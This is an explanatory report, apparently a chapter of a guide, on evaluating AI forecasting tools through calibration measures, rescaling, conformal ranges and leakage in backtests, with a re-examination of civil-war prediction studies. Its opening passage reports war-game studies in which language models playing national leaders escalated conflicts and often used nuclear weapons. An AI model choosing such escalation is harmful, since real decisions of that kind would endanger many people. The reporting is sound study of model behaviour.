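Some planners tell a language model to act as a head of government and watch what it does. This resembles forecasting a rival's next move, but the tournament results do not apply to it because they meas​ure how well models estimate what people will do. A model playing a role makes the choices itself, and they may not resemble those of the person it is meant to represent.

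*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where each model ran eight fictional countries. Each simulated day, the countries chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

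Newer models reason better about an opponent, but that has not made them cautious. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of nuclear powers. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. No real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises and several lost wars, so a planner who treated the 95% as a real-world probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The game had its own rules and incentives, and the models faced no real consequences when a bluff failed.

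*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Overall, the models and the experts often chose similar courses of action, which could easily persuade an observer that the simulation was realistic, but they differed significantly on individual decisions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the results changed with the choice of model and with whether it first had to write out a discussion among the players. In those discussions, the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily.

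In the same study, telling a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. If an intelligence service had asked how a rival country's cautious president and a possible hardline successor would each act, it would have received much the same answer for both.

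## Measuring and correcting overconfident forecasts

To measure a tool's calibration, a tester sorts its past forecasts into groups by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each group with the share of those forecast events that happened.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five language models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi. The questions closed after 1 October 2025, when the newest model's training data ended. The models saw only the questions and the rules for settling them. The table groups Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts.

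| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 19% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 33% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 33% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of predicted events that happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because unlikely events happen more often than forecast and likely ones less often. Claude's points mostly follow this pattern. If they all lay below the diagonal, the problem would be a general tendency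 to expect "yes", which needs a different correction.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*N*) × |*p*<sub>k</sub> − *o*<sub>k</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *N* forecasts fall in group *k*, *p*<sub>k</sub> is their average and *o*<sub>k</sub> is the share of those events that happened. Claude's calibration error was 0.120, or 12 percentage points. The top group has the widest gap, about 25 points, but it holds only 20 of the 300 forecasts, so it contributes less than 2 of the 12 points. The calibration error can therefore be low even when the few forecasts that would lead somebody to order an evacuation are badly miscalibrated.

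The measure is also unreliable when there are few cases. It counts gaps in either direction as positive, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same 300 forecasts as Claude would have a calibration error of about 0.06 on average. With 50 forecasts, chance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.14, which is more than Claude's total error.

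A gap between forecasts and outcomes can be due to chance when a group contains few forecasts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives an example from 178 questions on Polymarket. Of the events that bettors priced at 20–30%, only 12% happened, a gap of 13 percentage points. But the group had only 33 questions, so the gap was 1.7 standard errors. It was also the largest of ten gaps, and one in ten will often be that large by chance. A tester should show the number of forecasts beside each point on a calibration plot and look most closely at the groups near the decision's threshold. For a commissioner who acts at 10%, Claude's 68 forecasts below 20% matter more than the other 232.

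### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a tool assigns 100 events a 90% chance each, and 70 happen. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it had assigned each event a 70% chance, its score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap, (0.9 − 0.7)². A gap of 10 points would have added 0.01 to the score, and a gap of 30 points would have added 0.09.

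With several groups of forecasts, the Brier score equals

Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*N*)(*p*<sub>k</sub> − *o*<sub>k</sub>)² − Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*N*)(*o*<sub>k</sub> − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

where *ō* is the base rate across all the forecasts. (This is exact if every forecast in a group is the same.) The first term is the cost of poor calibration. The second term, called resolution, measures how well the groups separate events that happen from events that do not, and it lowers the score. The third is the score for always stating the base rate, which depends only on the events.

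The tool in the example gives every event the same probability, so its resolution is zero. Lowering its forecasts from 90% to 70% makes it perfectly calibrated, but it is still useless because it gives the base rate for every event. A second tool gives 50 of the same events a 90% chance, and 45 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of them happen. This tool is also perfectly calibrated, but its resolution of 0.04 lowers its Brier score to 0.17.

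The Brier skill score works like the measure of skill for hurricane tracks, with Brier scores in place of track errors:

1 − (tool's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Measured against the base rate, the overconfident tool has a skill score of −0.19, the corrected one 0 and the second tool 0.19. A negative score means that users would do better to use the base rate as their forecast. Testers usually calculate that rate from the test's outcomes, which puts the tool at a slight disadvantage because nobody could have known the rate beforehand.

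A forecaster can also rank events well while stating inaccurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its own chances of solving 87 open problems in mathematics. It gave itself 62% on average but solved nine, or about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better, and forecasting the base rate for every problem would have scored 0.093. Yet in random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability 71% of the time. An aid agency could use a tool like this to decide which district to visit first, but not whether any district needed a visit.

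### How overconfident language models are

Of the five models tested on KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error and GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.395. Only Claude beat the base rate, with a skill score of 0.057. Nel concludes that the other four were worse than uninformed guessing and that extended reasoning, which GPT-5.2 used, hurts calibration.

Both conclusions probably rest on a misreading of the models' confidence numbers. Nel asked each model for an answer, "yes" or "no", and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". But the instructions also said that a model that was 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like confidence in whichever answer it gave. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but on 299 of the 300 it gave a number that Nel's scoring treated as at least a 50% chance of "yes". When it answered "no" and wrote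 95, it was almost certainly reporting 95% confidence in "no". The other three models with negative skill scores show the same pattern less strongly, and Claude hardly shows it.

If these numbers were the models' confidence in their own answers, Nel's reported averages would imply Brier scores of roughly 0.22 to 0.26 for the four models, against 0.24 for the base rate. GPT-5.2's score would fall from 0.433 to about 0.25. The models would still be overconfident, though much less so. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, and it was right 65% of the time. When the five models' confidence was above 90%, they were wrong in 15% to 32% of cases, however the numbers are interpreted.

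Later studies of language models also find modest skill when the models cannot search for news. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On events from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, 11% to 15% better than the base rate. Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, did best, slightly ahead of the newer Opus 4.6, even though the other three Claude models may have known some outcomes because their training data ran past the start of that period. The systems that now match professional forecasters in tournaments use newer models than these and search for news.

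On a general test of confidence that does not involve forecasting, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found calibration errors of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The error for Claude Opus 4.6 was half that of Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer cannot assume that models from the same year, or even the same company, have similar calibration.

The direction of the errors also varies with the subject. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored three models on Metaculus questions, and events that the models put at about 50% typically happened less than half the time. In Claude's middle groups on KalshiBench, events also tended to happen less often than forecast. But in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models were too pessimistic about whether cancer drug trials would finish. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials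 finished.

### What guessing rates add

Tests of factual knowledge also provide evidence about confidence. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

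Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

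A high guessing rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because a knowledgeable model needs to guess less often. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong and had a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only 58% correctly but got fewer than 5% of all the questions wrong, because it usually declined to answer when it did not know.

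Guessing rates are only indirect evidence about forecasts. When asked about the past, a model can admit that it does not know the answer. Nobody knows whether a government will fall by June, but a forecaster who declines every such question is no use to a minister. The forecaster should instead express uncertainty as a moderate probability, which the benchmark does not ask for. A model that guesses freely about facts might still give sensible probabilities for events, and nobody has shown that models that guess more also forecast worse. The rates bear more directly on the evidence a model gathers for its forecast. If it invents the date of a ceasefire or the size of an army when its search finds nothing, even a well-reasoned forecast will start from a false premise.

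### Where the overconfidence comes from

Rare events leave too few examples to learn from. If a country has a 4% chance of a coup each year, it has about a 20% chance of going 40 years without one. A model trained on such a record has no way to distinguish a 4% risk from one near zero, so its forecast will depend on its designers' assumptions or on data from other countries. The clearest example is the weather model trained without strong storms, which missed them without indicating that its forecasts were uncertain.

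Distribution shift makes ranges too narrow even when a model has plenty of data. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve, and its 90% ranges, learned from quiet years, are the right width for those years. If a crisis doubles the typical error, those ranges will contain the outcome 59% of the time. The typical error has to roughly triple for 95% ranges to contain the outcome less than half the time, as happened with forecasts of COVID-19 cases during surges.

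Ensembles produce overconfidence when analysts treat agreement between models as independent evidence. Suppose four models each give an event a 70% chance, starting from even odds. If each had separate evidence, the combined odds would be (7/3)⁴, or a probability of about 97%. If all four had read the same news report, the probability should stay at 70%. When models forecast the cancer trials, each model's answers typically varied by about 2 percentage points between runs, but the models' average forecasts were 4 to 10 points too low. An analyst who used the spread between runs as the margin of error would have greatly underestimated how wrong the forecasts were.

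Different models can share errors too. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches, and all four were wrong about the same eight, having backed the favourite each time. These misses don't necessarily show a flaw in the agents, because favourites sometimes lose and four of those matches went to penalties. But a gambler who was four times as confident because all four agents agreed would have lost money on all eight.

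Training is another source of overconfidence in language models. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding the answers they want. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that this second stage significantly worsens calibration. One reason is that the software that scores the answers often gives higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models' confidence and overconfidence also rose during training on mathematics problems, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right.

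The reward can also encourage honest probabilities. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives an answer and the probability *q* that it is right. Part of its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *r*, the average reward is

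2*rq* − *q*²

which is highest when *q* = *r*. Overstating the chance therefore costs the model as much as understating it by the same amount. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, calibration suffered. When they used only the formula above, the model explored less on hard questions, possibly because it could avoid any penalty by giving its answer a probability near zero. Rewarding both worked best, and the better calibration carried over to other tests.

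Fluent text can hide doubt that the model has expressed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 was asked whether any AI system would pass 90% on a coding test by June 2025. The model had found scores of about 85%. It answered "Yes" and explained that, given the pace of progress, passing 90% was "more likely than not". A reader who saw only the "Yes" would mistake something like a 55% chance for a certainty. In another part of the study, the models described how a scientific project would proceed. GPT-5.4 scored 2.9 points higher out of ten for technical detail than for matching what the scientists later did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating a longer explanation as a sign of a better forecast.

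### Rescaling on past forecasts

With enough past forecasts, a tester can replace the stated probability in each group with the share of its events that happened. With fewer, the usual method is Platt scaling, which fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

log[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = *a* × log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *b*

Here *p* is the tool's probability and *p*′ is the corrected one. A value of *a* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and *b* moves them all up or down. For example, if *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%.

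Rescaling helps most when a tool is badly calibrated. In the cancer trial study, DeepSeek's model gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from always predicting the base rate. Platt scaling cut the model's score to 0.148. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear gain from rescaling for a forecasting system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and small gains for one built on Kimi K2.5. The gains were about twice as large when the Kimi system had not seen a market price, since the price already corrects some of the error.

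Market prices leave little to correct. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that bettors overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. However, a correction fitted on markets from before 2025 improved later forecasts about such goals by only 1.5%, which could be chance. A general correction, applied to prices one day after a market opened, improved forecasts by 2.5%.

Rescaling with a positive *a* never changes the order of a tool's forecasts, so it cannot fix the ranking when a tool puts the wrong districts first. It also works only if events given a certain probability keep happening as often as they did in the past, which can stop being true as soon as the subject changes. A correction fitted on the Metaculus questions would lower forecasts near 50%, and on the cancer trials it would have further lowered forecasts that were already too low.

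Correcting forecasts based on past results could be dangerous in a crisis if conditions have changed. Suppose that over ten dry years, floods followed only 8% of the forecasts in which a tool gave a 30% chance of flooding. The tool's next 30% forecast is corrected to 8%, which is below the commissioner's 10% threshold for action, so the commissioner does nothing. If the eleventh year is wet enough that the original 30% was accurate, the correction has hidden a good warning, and a flood may arrive with no one prepared. An agency should therefore keep the original probability beside the corrected one and record the conditions under which it fitted the correction.

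Some developers limit how extreme a forecast can be. Murphy's system normally keeps its forecasts between 2% and 98%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. But a decision maker whose threshold for acting is 1% would have to act on every forecast, however safe the situation.

### Averaging varied models

Averaging models' forecasts reduces overconfidence because forecasts that are too extreme in opposite directions offset each other. In Murphy's tests on past questions, accuracy rose as the system averaged more runs, up to five. Simple averaging also worked better than having another language model read the runs' reasoning and make a final forecast.

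Averaging several models' forecasts works only if their errors differ. Li, Li and Cong found that the correlation between models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on events before 2025 to 0.62 on events from mid-2025 onwards. They interpret the rise as a sign that models give similar, hedged forecasts when they cannot recall the outcome from training. The correlation overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, even those who reasoned independently. Still, the rise suggests that averaging may help less during crises, because they are new events. Averaging would not have corrected the models' shared early forecast that the Iran war would stay contained. Adding a forecast from people with their own sources is likely to help more than adding a fifth language model that uses the same news.

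Averaging can also overcorrect. If two analysts start from even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, the event has a probability of about 84%, but their average is still 70%. A tester therefore has to measure the calibration of the average itself and do any rescaling after averaging.

### Setting ranges from past errors

Many forecasts are quantities, such as a river's height or a number of refugees, and need a range. Conformal prediction bases the width of that range on the tool's past errors, not its stated confidence. Suppose a flood tool has forecast 19 past peaks of a river. The tester sorts the 19 errors from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, and takes the 18th for a 90% range. If that error is 0.8 metres and the new forecast is 8.6 metres, the range runs from 7.8 to 9.4 metres. In general, for a 90% range with *n* past errors, the tester takes the error whose rank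 is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

This works because the next error, if it comes from the same process as the first 19, is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when all 20 are ordered by size. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of those 19 is therefore at least 18 in 20. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, and whatever the distribution of its errors. The National Hurricane Center's cone is a simpler version of the same idea.

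Under the same rule, a 90% range needs at least nine past errors, a 95% range 19 and a 99% range 99. A developer with data on only eight past famines therefore cannot use the rule to produce a 90% range. The developer could add milder food shortages to the record, but would then have to assume that the tool's errors are no larger in a famine than in an ordinary bad harvest.

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the past cases used to calibrate it, and that assumption is its weak point in any crisis. Even if its ranges contain the outcome on 90% of days over a whole year, that figure is an average. Suppose 95 of every 100 days are ordinary and the ranges contain the outcome on 93% of them. The ranges can then miss on two-thirds of the five crisis days and still reach 90% overall. A tester can check for this by measuring the crisis days separately, if the record has enough of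 them.

Some versions of the method widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over a long series of forecasts, this brings the share of outcomes inside the range back to the target, even if conditions change. But the method widens the range only after misses, so the correction takes longer when forecasts are less frequent. A tool that forecasts river levels every day might adjust within a couple of weeks, while one that forecasts war deaths every month could need most of a year.

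## Testing a tool on past events

A backtest can cover years of coups or floods in a few days because the outcomes are already known. The main danger is leakage, which is information in the test that the tool could not have had at the time of the forecast. Leakage is often unintentional, and it makes a tool look better than it is.

### Running the test

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to test a tool that warns each month of coups in 20 unstable countries. The ministry should first record the exact model, its instructions, its data sources and the probability at which it raises an alarm, then change none of them. A developer who keeps adjusting a tool and rerunning the test will eventually get a good score by luck. If 20 versions each have a 60% chance of catching any given coup, and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one version will catch eight or more of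 ten coups.

The ministry then writes down the questions and the scoring rules. "Coup" needs a definition and a source that settles doubtful cases. The ministry also has to decide how soon a coup must follow an alarm for the alarm to count, because an alarm with no time limit about an unstable country will probably come true eventually.

Next, the tester rebuilds the data as they stood on each forecast date. For a forecast dated 1 March 2021, the tool may use only information that was available that day. If February's food prices came out in April, the tester leaves them out.

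The baselines must run on the same dates and data as the tool. For coups, they could be each country's past rate, a simple statistical model and, where people were betting, the market price, which a language model may do little more than copy. Tools and baselines should also answer the same questions. In tests of his own forecasting system, Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, so a tool can easily look better just because its questions were easier.

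One test period is seldom enough, because events in the same period share causes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that forecasts the events of 2025 from September 2024. If the tool treats one candidate's victory in the American presidential election as certain, it will do very well or very badly on dozens of questions, depending on who wins. When many tools are compared, the top-ranked one may be an overconfident one that guessed right. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

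After scoring the forecasts, the tester reports every hit, false alarm and missed event. A vendor's list of coups that its tool predicted does not show by itself that the tool is accurate, because a tool that raised an alarm for all 20 countries every month would have predicted them all.

### Splits, revisions and missing values

Developers usually fit a model to one part of the historical record and test it on the rest. If they divide the record at random, later events help predict earlier ones. Suppose a country was at war from 2012 to 2015. A random split puts some months of that war in the training data and others in the test data, so the model only has to fill the gaps between months it has already seen. A split by date prevents this. The developer might train the model on everything up to 2018 and test it on 2019, then add 2019 to the training data and test on 2020, as an agency would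 if it retrained its tool every year.

Even when the data is correctly split by date, a test can mislead if someone has revised the data since. The energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that "predicts" Enron's collapse from those databases is using numbers that investors did not have. If a health ministry first reported 200 cholera cases in a week and later corrected this to 900, a backtest on the corrected figure gives the tool information that nobody had at the time.

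Some statistical agencies keep the old versions of revised data. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested forecasts of American economic growth with an archive from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that preserves each data series as it stood every month. It scored the forecasts against the first published estimate of growth. Where no such archive exists, the tester can limit the data by date but cannot undo the revisions, and should say so. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that every study list the ways later information could still have leaked into the test.

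Filling in missing values can cause a less obvious leak. Records from poor or violent countries are full of gaps, and developers often fill them with estimates before they test a model. If the software uses the test data to make those estimates, the model's inputs can contain information about the outcomes it is supposed to predict. This happened in research on civil war.

### The civil-war studies

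In the late 2010s, several papers reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each factor, such as income or population, a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reran the analyses to check these claims. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, meaning errors that gave the models information they should not have had. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models were better, and all had appeared in leading political science journals.

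The first of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. More than 95% of the values in its test data were missing. The software that filled the gaps processed the training and test data together, and it used whether a war had broken out as one of its inputs. It therefore tended to give peaceful countries values typical of peace, and countries with a new war values typical of war. The random forest then predicted wars using values partly derived from whether those wars had happened.

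This error helped the complex model more than the simple ones. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows in its appendix that the invented figures for agricultural exports fell in a narrow band for peaceful cases. A random forest can learn that values inside a band mean peace. Logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls as exports grow, so it gained less from the error.

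Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values, so their work had the same problem. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. Their inputs included other researchers' counts of civil wars in progress, as well as the war's length, which is blank if there was no war.

The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression after Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the errors. The first three rows use AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last row gives the share of correct answers.

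| Paper | Complex model, as published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 99.0% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

The lead of Wang's model over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and even that depended on splitting the data at random into training and test sets. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on data from before 1988 and tested them on later years, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

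The corrected accuracy for Kaufman and colleagues was 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% achieved by forecasting that each country would stay as it was the year before, at war or at peace. They had used a much weaker baseline, which always predicted peace and was right 86.1% of the time. Their abstract also described the task as predicting the start of civil wars, but the models predicted whether a war was under way, which is far easier because most wars last more than a year.

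Complex models might still beat logistic regression in some cases. The re-examination covers papers published between 2016 and 2021, and some of the corrected scores still rest on poor data. One test set is missing 95% of its values, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they do not endorse it even without the leak. Buyers should worry most that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that developers answer 21 written questions about possible leakage, but an outsider can check the answers only with the code and data. They also found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting at least 294 papers, so civil-war research is not unusually careless.

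### Search results and questions that reveal the answer

Many language-model forecasters search the web, and developers who test them on past events usually limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such date filters on 393 old forecasting questions. Google's filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

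One question, opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but updated by its owners through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. One about NATO, supposedly last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war before 2024.

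El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of these pages and asked it to forecast 93 events from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. A developer who saw only the last score would conclude that searching had made the model an excellent forecaster, when almost all of the improvement came from leakage. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers chose questions for which the search had revealed the answer.

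Even with the leaky pages removed, today's search engine can still reveal later events through the way it ranks old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The safest source is a frozen collection of pages saved before the event, searched with software that also predates the event or is too simple to have learned from later ones.

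The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a test from 2024 contains only questions that have been settled, and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes, since a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way. A tester should include a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions written afterwards from news reports are also suspect, because reporters seldom cover things that did not happen. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

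Murphy's system has a serious defence against using information from after the forecast date. It filters searches by date, has a second language model reject any result that contains later information, cuts off its data sources at the forecast date and blocks web pages that would announce the outcome. Murphy then had a language model from another company audit the search results for 200 questions. It flagged 21 of the roughly 1,375 results returned to the forecaster, or 1.5%. But they came from 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, so almost one in five of those questions may have been contaminated.

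The audit relied on a language model's judgment and did not measure how far the leaks had changed the forecasts. The defences also removed about 30% of the results that the auditor had labelled clean, leaving the system with less evidence than it would have in real use. Its score could therefore be too high or too low. Murphy reports that the system did better than three leading rivals on shared questions, two of them by a statistically significant margin. Those rivals had submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so leakage could have helped only Murphy's system.

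### Models that have already read the outcome

Even without searching, a language model may know the outcome of a past event from its training data. Some testers therefore tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models, using questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, and compared the scores with those on questions settled after all the models' training had ended. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of scores. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because the training data contain so many reports of elections and wars.

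Telling a model to ignore later events fails because the instruction changes what the model writes without removing what it has learned. Training has already adjusted the numbers inside the model to make the true outcome seem more likely. Reading the model's reasoning does not help much either. Models that wrote out long chains of reasoning mentioned later events in only about 1% of cases, yet they had larger gaps than the others.

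Some of the remaining gap could be due to differences between the two sets of questions. The strongest evidence comes from questions about late 2024 that two models answered. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136 despite the instruction, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, the DeepSeek model did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

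A common check for this kind of leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable, because a model also has more legitimate background knowledge about the months near its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, which the model could not have memorized. Four of the five still did better on the earlier of these events, the pattern testers usually take for leakage.

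Zhang and Stadie also show why a faint memory is enough to spoil a test. Suppose the honest forecast is *h*, the outcome is *o* (1 or 0), and memory pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The forecast becomes

(1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*

and its Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest one. If a model would honestly have given a war a 20% chance and the war happened, its score would have been 0.64. A memory that pulls it halfway, to 60%, cuts the score to 0.16, so half the memory brings three-quarters of the benefit. If the honest forecast was already 95%, the same pull improves the score by only 0.002. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that surprised everyone, which are the ones a crisis tool exists to predict.

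To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. With 64 documents about each question, the copy that had seen the outcomes gained 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

Measuring leakage in a real model requires comparing it with something that cannot know the outcome, such as a similar model with a different cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts that its predecessors made before the events. They found that GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, a sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs of three other models, but their tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or more, so those models may still have leakage.

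Arunkumar and colleagues found that a model can do better than random guessing on past events without having seen the outcomes in its training data. They gave models only a date and asked whether the American economy had grown quickly or slowly in that quarter. Some models trained only on earlier text still reached an AUC of up to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, apparently because they associated certain periods with growth. A tester who used 0.5 as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that these models had memorized the outcomes.

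The simplest precaution is to test a model only on events after its release. The official training cutoff is less safe, because a model may know about later events. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in the middle of that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a meeting. Using the release date limits the number of test events, since a model released six months ago can be tested on only six months of events.

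### Ten coups and 58 alarms

Suppose the ministry's backtest covers 20 countries for 50 months, or 1,000 country-months. There were ten coups and the tool caught eight of them. Its true hit rate could be well below or above 80%, because ten cases are very few. If it caught a share *p* of *n* events, a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson gives a 95% interval of

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

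where *z* is 1.96. For eight out of ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. The tool might miss half of all coups or almost none. With 80 out of 100 the interval would be 71% to 87%. The formula also treats the coups as independent. If four of the ten were in neighbouring countries where one junta inspired the next, the real uncertainty is greater.

Researchers often leave out the uncertainty in their test results. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined did not test whether the differences between models could be due to chance. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), reported an AUC of 0.85 for a model tested on only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% interval was 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the paper.

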